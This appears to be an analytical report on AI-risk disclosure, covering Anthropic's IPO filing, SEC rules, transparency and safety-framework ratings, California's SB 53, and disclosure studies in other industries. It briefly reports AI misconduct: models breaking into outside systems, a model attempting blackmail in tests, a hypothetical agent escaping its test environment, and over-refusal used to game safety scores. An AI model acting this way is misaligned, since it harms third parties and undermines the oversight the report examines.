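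Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are liable too, but they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. This gave 22 banks a strong reason to question Anthropic before the sale, so the law prompted private inquiry. But the banks only had to check that the document was accurate, and an accurate account of an alarming danger could have satisfied them.

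*The State of AI*, a website, argues that the warnings should be taken more seriously because they appear as risk factors, which carry legal liability. For years, it argues, Anthropic lost little by talking about existential risk, because the talk helped its reputation as the careful company. There is something to this, but liability mainly deters understatement, since nobody has won much from a company for warning about a disaster that did not happen.

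For that reason, liability also produces boilerplate. If the share price falls, a warning on page 70 helps the company argue that buyers knew the risk. Lawyers can add a warning in a few sentences, and leaving one out could cost the company billions, so they include everything from extinction to the loss of key staff. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. Diario Popular found the break-ins on page 48 of Anthropic's document and the training delay on page 52. In 1976 the Supreme Court feared that companies would bury shareholders in disclosures like these.

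Lawyers can also choose wording that is accurate but not very informative. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose existential risks, particularly through misuse or if systems were "allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". thezvi complains that existential risk is mentioned only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence leaves out who might allow systems that much autonomy, which could include Anthropic itself.

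Courts have set one useful limit on warnings by holding that a company can mislead investors if it calls something a risk after it has already happened. Facebook warned investors in its annual report for 2016 that third parties might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal the following year without deciding it. The same appeals court covers California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to write that four models had broken into outside systems rather than warn only that models could do so.

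### After the listing

The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November 2026, and the shares were due to start trading on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic announced on 20 November that the share offering had closed. The company now has to file annual, quarterly and event-driven reports, and should publish its first annual report early in 2027.

The most relevant new duty comes from the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. A listed company must report a material cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it can't unreasonably delay that decision. The US attorney general can postpone publication if it would endanger national security or public safety. If someone stole Claude's weights, Anthropic would almost certainly have to tell the public, even if the theft injured nobody. California's incident rule doesn't cover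 thefts that cause no injuries.

The rule covers attacks on a company's own systems and the information held on them. If Claude broke into a hospital's network, the affected systems would be the hospital's, so Anthropic generally wouldn't have to report the incident under this rule. Anthropic could report it voluntarily, or might have to mention it in a later annual report if it led to a large lawsuit.

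Listed companies can keep quiet about a lot between reports, because American law imposes no general duty to publish every material fact immediately. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence. If Anthropic found in February that an unreleased model could help a novice make a pathogen, it might have no duty under securities law to tell anyone that month. It might never have one if it fixed the problem before release and the business didn't suffer.

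Listing also makes one kind of private inquiry harder. Under Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, a listed company that tells a material fact to an investor likely to trade on it must also disclose it to the public, unless the investor has agreed to keep it confidential. A fund manager who asks Anthropic about safety may now get a less informative answer than she would have before. The rule mostly doesn't restrict what a company can tell its customers and suppliers.

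### OpenAI's draft

The public can read little about a company before it lists. Any draft OpenAI has sent to the SEC, for example, is still confidential. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic raises $81B in record IPO, eclipsing SpaceX debut* reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* relays Sam Altman's explanation that OpenAI delayed its offering to address safety concerns. If so, those concerns have also delayed the document in which investors would have read about safety problems.

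On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft, that it hadn't set a price or number of shares, and that the offering would depend on market conditions. For the next 147 days, outsiders learned about the draft's contents only from journalists who had seen a copy.

According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish its registration statement and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Readers can then compare versions to find warnings that the company added, softened or removed. But if OpenAI abandoned its offering before that deadline, it might never have to publish any of the drafts.

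### Harm that never reaches the share price

The materiality test may not protect the people who lose most from a dangerous model. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for presenting job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes only as possible costs to Anthropic. The test wouldn't require a company to disclose $1 billion of harm that its model caused to outsiders if shareholders lost nothing.

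Defenders of the investor test can reply that harm to other people usually also hurts the company. In *Corporate Reporting*, Lipton (2022) sets out the theory that regulators fine companies that break the law, consumers avoid harmful products, and employees leave for better employers. If all of this happens, shareholders have to care about the victims. For AI, the theory fails when nobody can trace the harm or when the developer could pay for only part of it.

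Some shareholders, such as an index fund that owns a slice of every large company, would lose money if an AI accident damaged banks, airlines and hospitals, even if the developer survived. But courts judge an event against the activities of the company that issued the shares, so the fund's losses on its other holdings don't obviously make a fact material.

In *Not Everything is About Investors*, Lipton (2019) pointed out that regulators, competitors, employees and local communities have long relied on securities filings, which anyone can read. She argued that this system was breaking down as large companies became more able to stay private, and that companies should have a separate duty to disclose to people other than investors.

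Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" setting out the harms that AI imposes on people outside the company. He has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, and suggests comparing it with Anthropic's registration statement to see what is missing. By his count, that filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. The Public Risk Statement would have to explain who checks an AI system's work, and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He bases the proposal on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which already has to report on how it serves the people it affects.

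Under the proposal, Anthropic could report a harm only if it knew that its own product was involved, and its customers hold much of the information Chakravorti wants. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who labelled traumatic material. None of them was evidently harmed by Anthropic. A voluntary statement would also carry less liability than a registration statement. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", so its lawyers would probably produce another long list of possibilities.

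Chakravorti's argument that these costs will eventually matter to shareholders also weakens the case for the separate statement. If the costs are material, Anthropic should already be disclosing them to investors. The separate statement is needed most for harms that shareholders will never pay for. The SEC is unlikely to push for it, because its chair, Paul Atkins, wants materiality to investors to determine what companies disclose.

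### An AI version of the cyber rule

Strauss and colleagues, who work on AI disclosure at the Social Science Research Council, would keep the investor test and use it harder. They collected 7,856 notices about AI that 1,741 companies had filed on Form 8-K between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned commercial matters such as partnerships, licences and computing contracts, and safety rarely came up. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, sorted the notices that had enough text by tone:

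| Tone | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,952 | 67% |
| Negative | 1,367 | 18% |
| Neutral | 1,121 | 15% |

The largest technology companies filed very few notices about AI. In almost three years, Amazon filed 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Google 9. Many companies used a voluntary catch-all category for AI events. Strauss and colleagues take this as a sign that companies don't know where such events belong or when they are material.

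The brief proposes that the SEC:

- publish guidance on which AI incidents are material
- add an AI incident category to Form 8-K, modelled on the cyber rule
- require a section on AI in every annual report, covering who oversees it, how the company tests it and which outside suppliers it depends on
- keep prosecuting companies that make misleading claims about AI

It also calls for reversing the 2012 changes, for example by counting the investors behind each vehicle and limiting how much a company can raise before it has to register.

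The figures are good evidence that companies like to announce good news, but weaker evidence that they are hiding bad news. Form 8-K has categories for contracts and financial results, so a search for AI will find many of both. Most of the 1,741 companies don't develop frontier models and may have had no serious incident to report. A stronger test would start with known incidents and check how many the companies had reported.

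A company would file under the new category when an AI failure meaningfully affected its operations, customers, compliance or finances. Strauss and colleagues give the examples of a model that misprices loans and an outage that interrupts a service. This trigger makes sense for a bank's shareholders and avoids a flood of notices about routine model updates, but it comes too late for catastrophic risk. A company would probably not have to file if an agent escaped its test environment without doing damage, or if a test showed that a model had become dangerous. Strauss and colleagues deliberately based the trigger on business effects rather than measures of what a model can do. They do suggest that important changes to safeguards could count as material, which would help if a developer loosened its protections to win customers.

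Another fair objection is that the proposal duplicates existing law, since a listed company already can't mislead investors about a material AI failure. But the cyber rule faced the same objection, and Strauss and colleagues think the rule led companies to report more quickly and made their reports easier to compare. A separate category also makes it harder for a company's lawyers to say they didn't know where to report something.

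None of this would reach a company that stays private.

### Should size alone be enough?

Shareholder count is an odd way to decide which companies the public can know about. A developer could have 200 institutional shareholders, a valuation of $500 billion and a million business customers, and still be under the threshold. dornamoini's newsletter essay *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* uses this as its central example. It proposes requiring such companies to register once they pass some measure of size, such as valuation, revenue, capital raised or number of employees. They would file the usual annual and quarterly reports without having to list their shares.

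The essay acknowledges the main objection, which is that Cargill, Koch Industries and Mars are huge private companies and the country manages without public access to their accounts. Its reply is that other businesses now depend on frontier models much as they depend on electricity. When OpenAI's services failed for about 12 hours in June 2025, customer service tools that other companies had built on them stopped working too. This is a strong argument for telling customers about outages and financial weakness, but a weaker one for publishing executives' pay.

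A size trigger would also be harder to introduce than the essay suggests. The essay says it would need no new agency or statute, but Congress wrote the present thresholds into law. The SEC could probably change how it counts shareholders, while a test based on revenue or valuation would probably need Congress. Valuation is also a poor measure for private companies, because they can go years without a market price, and founders who dislike publicity could raise money in ways that keep the official figure low.

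The essay describes registration as "not a safety regime". It would give outsiders a private developer's accounts, contracts and risk factors, with the same bias towards investors as Anthropic's. A small developer with a dangerous model would remain exempt. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic already file these reports, so among the leading American developers the change would mainly affect OpenAI, which may list its shares before Congress could pass it.

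## How good is what developers have published so far?

Developers published system cards and safety frameworks for years before any AI safety law required them to. Two groups of researchers have graded these documents, one on how much companies reveal about their models and the other on how firmly they commit to dealing with severe risks.

### Marks out of 100

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their flagship model. ("Foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth a point: 34 about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 about the model itself; and 36 about what happens after release. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each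 company then saw its draft score and could correct it or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Documents that were already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that the companies wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies, and the researchers' own searches for six |

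Much of the rise in 2024 was new information. Companies published something new on about 17 questions each, because the researchers had asked.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and made many of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for saying that its model could do "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The index also added four companies, including xAI and the image company Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points each.

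There is better evidence that companies became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

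The index measures how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, partly by disclosing details such as its water use and the cost of building its model. Only ten of the 100 questions deal directly with a model's risks and built-in safeguards, and companies did poorly on those. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. This roughly fits the economics of disclosure, since a good coding score attracts customers. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing risks could make lawsuits more likely.

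Only three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

Pressure from business customers may help a little. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three top scorers, all sell mainly to businesses. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid ranking very low but see little benefit in ranking very high.

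### Twelve frameworks, and a top mark of 34%

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve safety frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Its 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

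Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

The frameworks were strongest on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50%. Some also made fairly detailed commitments on protecting model weights, probably because they could borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. The weakest areas were these:

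- No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has yet identified.
- Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.
- No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The last gap matters to any lender or customer who relies on an outside evaluation, because they can't tell whether the developer had a bad finding removed.

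Some commitments also depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, and Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones. A bank reading either document would have to know what every other developer was doing to predict what Meta or Anthropic would do. One company's lower standards could also lead the others to lower theirs.

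Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which means many of the gaps come from choice. The marks are for promises rather than results, so a developer could score well for a clear threshold that is far too high, while one with excellent internal practices and a short framework would score badly.

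The table shows both sets of marks for five leading developers. Each index column covers only five questions, so each answer counts for 20 percentage points.

| Developer | Transparency on risks (Wan and colleagues) | Transparency on built-in safeguards (Wan and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 80% | 33% |
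| Meta | 20% | 0% | 21% |
| Google | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 16% |

### Kept, broken and rewritten promises

The twelve companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and they did. Six others that made the same promise, including Mistral AI, had not published one by the time of the SaferAI study.

Developers have been less reliable about system cards. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without one, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. It published a card the following month, after safety researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised the company. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its card about three weeks later, so customers who started using the model on its first day had no card to consult. That September, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary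 model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported concern among civil society groups that Google DeepMind's new way of releasing models failed to meet its commitments.

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, according to an assessment that Stelling and colleagues cite. The final framework came out a month after the model and had no such thresholds. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but nobody could hold the company to them afterwards.

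The final version also replaced "would" with "may" throughout and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards. Google DeepMind made similar changes in 2025. One of its thresholds had covered AI that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers instead to "historical rates", a much vaguer baseline. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who decides.

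Neither company clearly explained why it had weakened these commitments. Anthropic handled a bigger retreat better. When it removed its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, in February 2026, it published its reasoning at length. Investors might find that reasoning unconvincing, but they would know the pledge was gone.

Direct questions from researchers have also led to new disclosures. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had voluntarily committed to the Biden administration to protect their model weights, among other things. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of the improvement to the index itself. This is encouraging for private inquiry, though the people asking were academics who published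 the answers. There is no public sign that a lender or customer prompted any of these changes.

### What changed when the law took effect

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, would require Google DeepMind to explain revisions like those it made in 2025.

The law hasn't necessarily made the documents better. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's older, voluntary policy instead, because it was more comprehensive. If other developers also keep two documents, the legally binding one may be less comprehensive than the voluntary one, which they can rewrite more freely.

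Another California law, AB 2013, shows the risk of vague requirements. It took effect at about the same time and requires developers to describe their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's response as a short document with high-level statements, such as that the company also uses synthetic data. Google published a similarly brief statement to cover all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. A customer worried about a particular dataset would learn very little from either document.

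SB 53 may have faced its first test within six weeks of taking effect. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

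OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's system card.

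The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it used other tests as proxies and asked its internal experts to confirm the result.

OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but it published the clarification with the model, so nobody who read the framework in January could have relied on it. The company could have avoided the dispute by revising the framework before releasing the model, which the law allows. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets".

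The complaint shows that mandatory publication can help outsiders. The Midas Project made its case without special access, by comparing the framework with what OpenAI had published about the model. It could have made the same comparison a year earlier, but breaking the promise would not have violated SB 53 then.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No outcome has become public, and there have been no reports of a penalty under SB 53. That could mean that developers are obeying the law, or that nobody can tell whether they are. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

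Florida sued OpenAI under other laws in June 2026, alleging that the company had used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

Early assessments of SB 53 itself were cautious. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. Scott Wiener, the state senator who proposed the law, said in February that it was too soon to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also thought California might bring back outside audits under its next governor.

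By November there was still little to measure. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report, was mainly a guide to carrying out the law. It listed some basic choices California faced, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. It also called for a stronger evaluation system and for the government to get enough information about serious incidents. Three people who worked on the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.

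### More than the law asked for

Developers can fairly reply that much of this record exists because they chose to create it. No AI safety law required Anthropic to reveal in 2025 that one of its models had attempted blackmail in most runs of a test. Hersey notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also voluntarily gave government testers in the United States and Britain access to their models.

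Some voluntary commitments go further than SB 53. G42 promised annual outside audits, which California doesn't require. Anthropic's May 2025 policy ruled out non-disparagement agreements that could discourage employees from publicly raising safety concerns, which California's whistleblower protection doesn't cover.

Developers also need some freedom to revise their frameworks, because nobody yet knows which precautions work best. But this doesn't justify revising them without explanation.

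Security is a weaker reason to withhold information than it may seem. Wan and colleagues think companies can describe how they protect their model weights, in the detail the index requires, with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google earned the index's point for this disclosure, even though they withheld other information on security grounds.

### Reading a system card

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is a good example of what a counterparty can learn, because the dispute brought out its main safety claims. The table shows what three possible readers could learn from those claims, as Nolan and OpenAI's spokesperson describe them.

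| Reader | A question the card helps to answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Has the model reached a level of danger that could attract lawsuits or regulation? Yes, for cyberattacks. | How much revenue would OpenAI lose if it had to withdraw the model? |
| Hospital | Did OpenAI think the model needed its safeguards against deception and sabotage? No. | How often would the model damage the hospital's own software? |
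| Insurer | What kind of claim should it worry about? Cyberattacks. | How likely is a claim, and how many policyholders could one fault affect? |

The lender gets a useful warning, but a system card describes a model, and the lender's other questions are about the company. The lender would still have to ask OpenAI for sales figures, contracts and insurance policies.

Suppose the hospital wants the model to maintain its appointment software and plans to leave it working unattended overnight. The hospital would want to know that OpenAI had doubts about how to measure long-range autonomy, so that it could ask for the proxy tests or keep a person in charge. But it would have to read the card alongside the framework to understand why the missing safeguards mattered. The Midas Project did this, but a hospital's purchasing department might not.

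The hospital should also be careful with benchmark scores, because a model may do well on a test by remembering the answers if its training data included the questions. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a buyer couldn't tell how far to discount a high score.

If the hospital relied on a claim that turned out to be false, it couldn't sue OpenAI for breaking SB 53 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). It would have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

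The insurer has the hardest job because it needs to estimate the probability of a claim. Suppose it offers $10 million of cover against a cyberattack by an AI agent. The expected annual cost is $10,000 if the chance of a claim each year is one in 1,000, and $100,000 if it is one in 100. The "high" rating is compatible with either figure, so the insurer might charge ten times too much or too little. It would learn more from a record of how the model had behaved in use, which a card published on release day can't contain.

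## Has mandatory disclosure reduced harm in other industries?

California's frontier AI law has applied for only about a year, and the catastrophes it is meant to prevent are rare, so nobody can yet measure whether it has made them less likely. Better evidence on mandatory disclosure comes from industries where harm is frequent enough to measure, such as mining and heart surgery.

Most of the studies use a difference-in-differences design, which compares a group that a disclosure law covered with one that it didn't, before and after the law took effect. If injuries fall by 20% in the first group and 8% in the second, the researchers attribute the 12-point difference to the law. This estimate is reliable only if injuries would have changed at the same pace in both groups without the law.

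### Mine records that anyone could look up

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal mine-safety regulator had already kept a public database of each mine's inspections, violations and injuries since 2000, and it usually posted inspection results within a day. John D. Rockefeller IV, one of the state's senators, complained that companies had no duty to publish their safety records themselves.

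The Dodd-Frank Act requires mine owners that file reports with the SEC to list their serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector issues an imminent danger order, the owner must also file a Form 8-K within four business days. The rule revealed almost nothing new, so it is a good test of whether it is enough for outsiders to be able to look information up.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines owned by SEC filers with 23,533 other mines, using data from 2002 to 2013. After the disclosure rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the affected mines relative to the others. Serious injuries, meaning those that killed or permanently disabled miners or kept them off work for at least a week, fell by 13%.

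Inspectors could have caused the fall in citations by going easier on companies that now had more to lose. But minor citations, which companies didn't have to report, fell too, and so did injuries. Public anger after the disaster might also have affected listed companies more than private ones. To check, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that followed an earlier disaster and applied to every mine. Listed and private companies had responded to that law in much the same way.

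Putting the records in financial reports probably mattered because the database was awkward to use. It often recorded a mine under a subsidiary's name, and outsiders had no ready list of the mines each publicly traded company owned. The new reports gave totals under the parent company's name, and senior managers had to certify them.

Investors also reacted to the filings. Share prices barely moved when the regulator posted imminent danger orders only on its website, but fell by an average of 0.7% over five trading days once companies also had to file the orders with the SEC. Mutual funds' holdings fell more than twice as much as when an order appeared only on the website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. The share-price evidence is weaker than the injury evidence because three quarters of the companies never filed such a notice and some of the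 results are only marginally significant.

As safety improved, miners at the affected mines produced about 7% less coal per hour, which Christensen and colleagues estimate raised labour costs by 0.9% of revenue.

This counts against the view that private inquiry is enough. Investors had money at stake and could read the records for free, without asking anyone's permission, yet mines became safer only when the law required companies to report the records to them. But private investors seem to have supplied much of the pressure after that. Congress did not include a materiality test, so a company has to report its serious citations even if no reasonable investor would care about them.

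### Salt in the streams

People who live downstream from a gas well usually own no part of it, so they are more like the third parties an AI model could harm. Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces fluid into rock deep underground to release oil and gas, and produces large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater. Starting around 2010, many American states required operators to disclose the location and operator of each newly fractured well and the chemicals in the fluid.

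Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, combined data on 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 surface water measurements from 2006 to 2019. They compared concentrations of four salts typical of fracking wastewater in areas with fracking and nearby areas without it. After the states' disclosure rules took effect, concentrations fell by 9% to 14%, though the result for one of the salts, bromide, was generally not statistically significant.

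Salt levels did not fall significantly in areas that had only conventional wells, which the rules didn't cover. Salts typically surge three to six months after drilling starts, and that surge shrank by 22%. Operators drilled only slightly fewer wells, so most of the improvement came from handling wastewater more carefully.

After the disclosure rules took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common, even though the rules gave residents no new power to shut a well. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group. This is encouraging for AI because salt in a stream is hard to trace to one operator, and the victims of an AI model may find it just as hard to identify its developer.

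Residents also protected themselves by buying bottled water. Planetizen (2024) describes a study in which households in affected areas bought 13% more of it on average after the disclosures. But they had to pay for this protection, and households have nothing comparable to buy against a pathogen that someone designed with an AI model's help.

### Chemical plants that measure themselves

Bonetti and colleagues could use independent water measurements, so they didn't have to rely on what operators reported. The older and better-known Toxics Release Inventory is harder to assess. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It requires American plants to report how much of each listed chemical they release every year.

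By the end of the 1990s, reported releases had fallen by nearly half, which supporters of disclosure often cite as a success. But many of the figures are the plants' own estimates, and a plant can lower its estimate by changing its calculation method. Researchers also can't easily compare releases before and after the law, because no similar reporting existed before it.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked companies' pollution reports against government air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large reductions that companies reported, and the reports on lead and nitric acid looked particularly unreliable. Some of the reported fall was probably real, since embarrassed managers have good reason to cut pollution, but they have equally good reason to lower their estimates.

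### The restaurant grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card to display in the window after each hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5%. An A increased revenue by 5% compared with a B, whereas hygiene scores had not affected revenue before the cards.

Scores could have risen just because inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. Admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates it identified.

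Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found another explanation. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had peaked in Southern California in 1994, and illness was still falling from that peak when Los Angeles introduced the cards. Applying the original method to Southern California counties that hadn't changed their grading produced almost the same apparent effect. With a more suitable comparison group and a corrected model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

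Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to northern and central California, and that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this spillover implausible because the cards would have had to work as strongly and quickly across ten counties as in Los Angeles itself. The outbreak, by contrast, apparently came mainly from one large egg ranch, and the state had responded with stricter rules for egg producers.

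The outbreak is the better explanation. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those may still be right, but they show only that customers and restaurants responded to the grades. A later study of New York City is more favourable. After the city introduced letter grades, its rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). This supports the case for grades but doesn't settle it, because it is a single comparison from one city.

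Restaurants also provide a field test of unraveling. Maricopa County, Arizona, made its inspection grades voluntary in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade being posted online. Among restaurants that earned an A, the better ones were less likely to post it, perhaps because they thought their reputations were enough. A diner who assumed that a missing grade was a bad one would have avoided some of the cleanest kitchens in the county.

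### Surgeons and the sickest patients

Disclosure can also make things worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart-bypass patients, first by hospital and then by surgeon. Early studies of New York found large improvements, but they included only patients who had the operation.

A hypothetical example shows why that is misleading. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. His overall death rate is 3.6%. If he turns the very sick patients away, his rate falls to 2%. But if 20% of the patients he turned away die without the operation, his record has improved even though four of them died instead of two.

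The states adjusted their figures for how ill each patient was, but surgeons know things about their patients that the data leave out. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they had begun to accept only healthier patients because of the report cards.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided the problem by studying all elderly Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery, so surgeons couldn't choose who was in the sample. Compared with other states, New York and Pennsylvania did better at matching patients to hospitals. But surgery also shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose, and sicker patients did worse. Hospitals gave some severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards didn't count, according to a summary by the University of Bristol. Dranove and colleagues concluded that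 the cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

Safety reports could create the same incentive for AI developers. If the public judges developers by how many incidents they report, the one that searches its records most thoroughly will look the most dangerous. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching through old agent runs, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to report. A developer judged on how often its model refuses dangerous biology questions could improve its score by training the model to refuse harmless ones too, which would make the model less useful to medical researchers.

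### Investors and the 1964 law

Securities law is the oldest large experiment in mandatory disclosure in the United States, and economists long doubted that it had achieved much. *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (Stigler, 1964) found that, relative to the market, investors in new shares did about as badly in the 1920s, before the SEC existed, as they did after the Second World War. But a depression and a world war separated the two periods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of disclosure.

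Congress provided a better test that same year, when it extended the disclosure rules for companies on the main stock exchanges to large companies whose shares traded elsewhere. These companies had to give shareholders audited accounts and details of insiders' trades. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares them with companies whose duties hadn't changed. The most affected companies' shares rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Between the law's proposal and its taking effect, those shares outperformed the comparison companies' shares by 11.5% to 22.1%.

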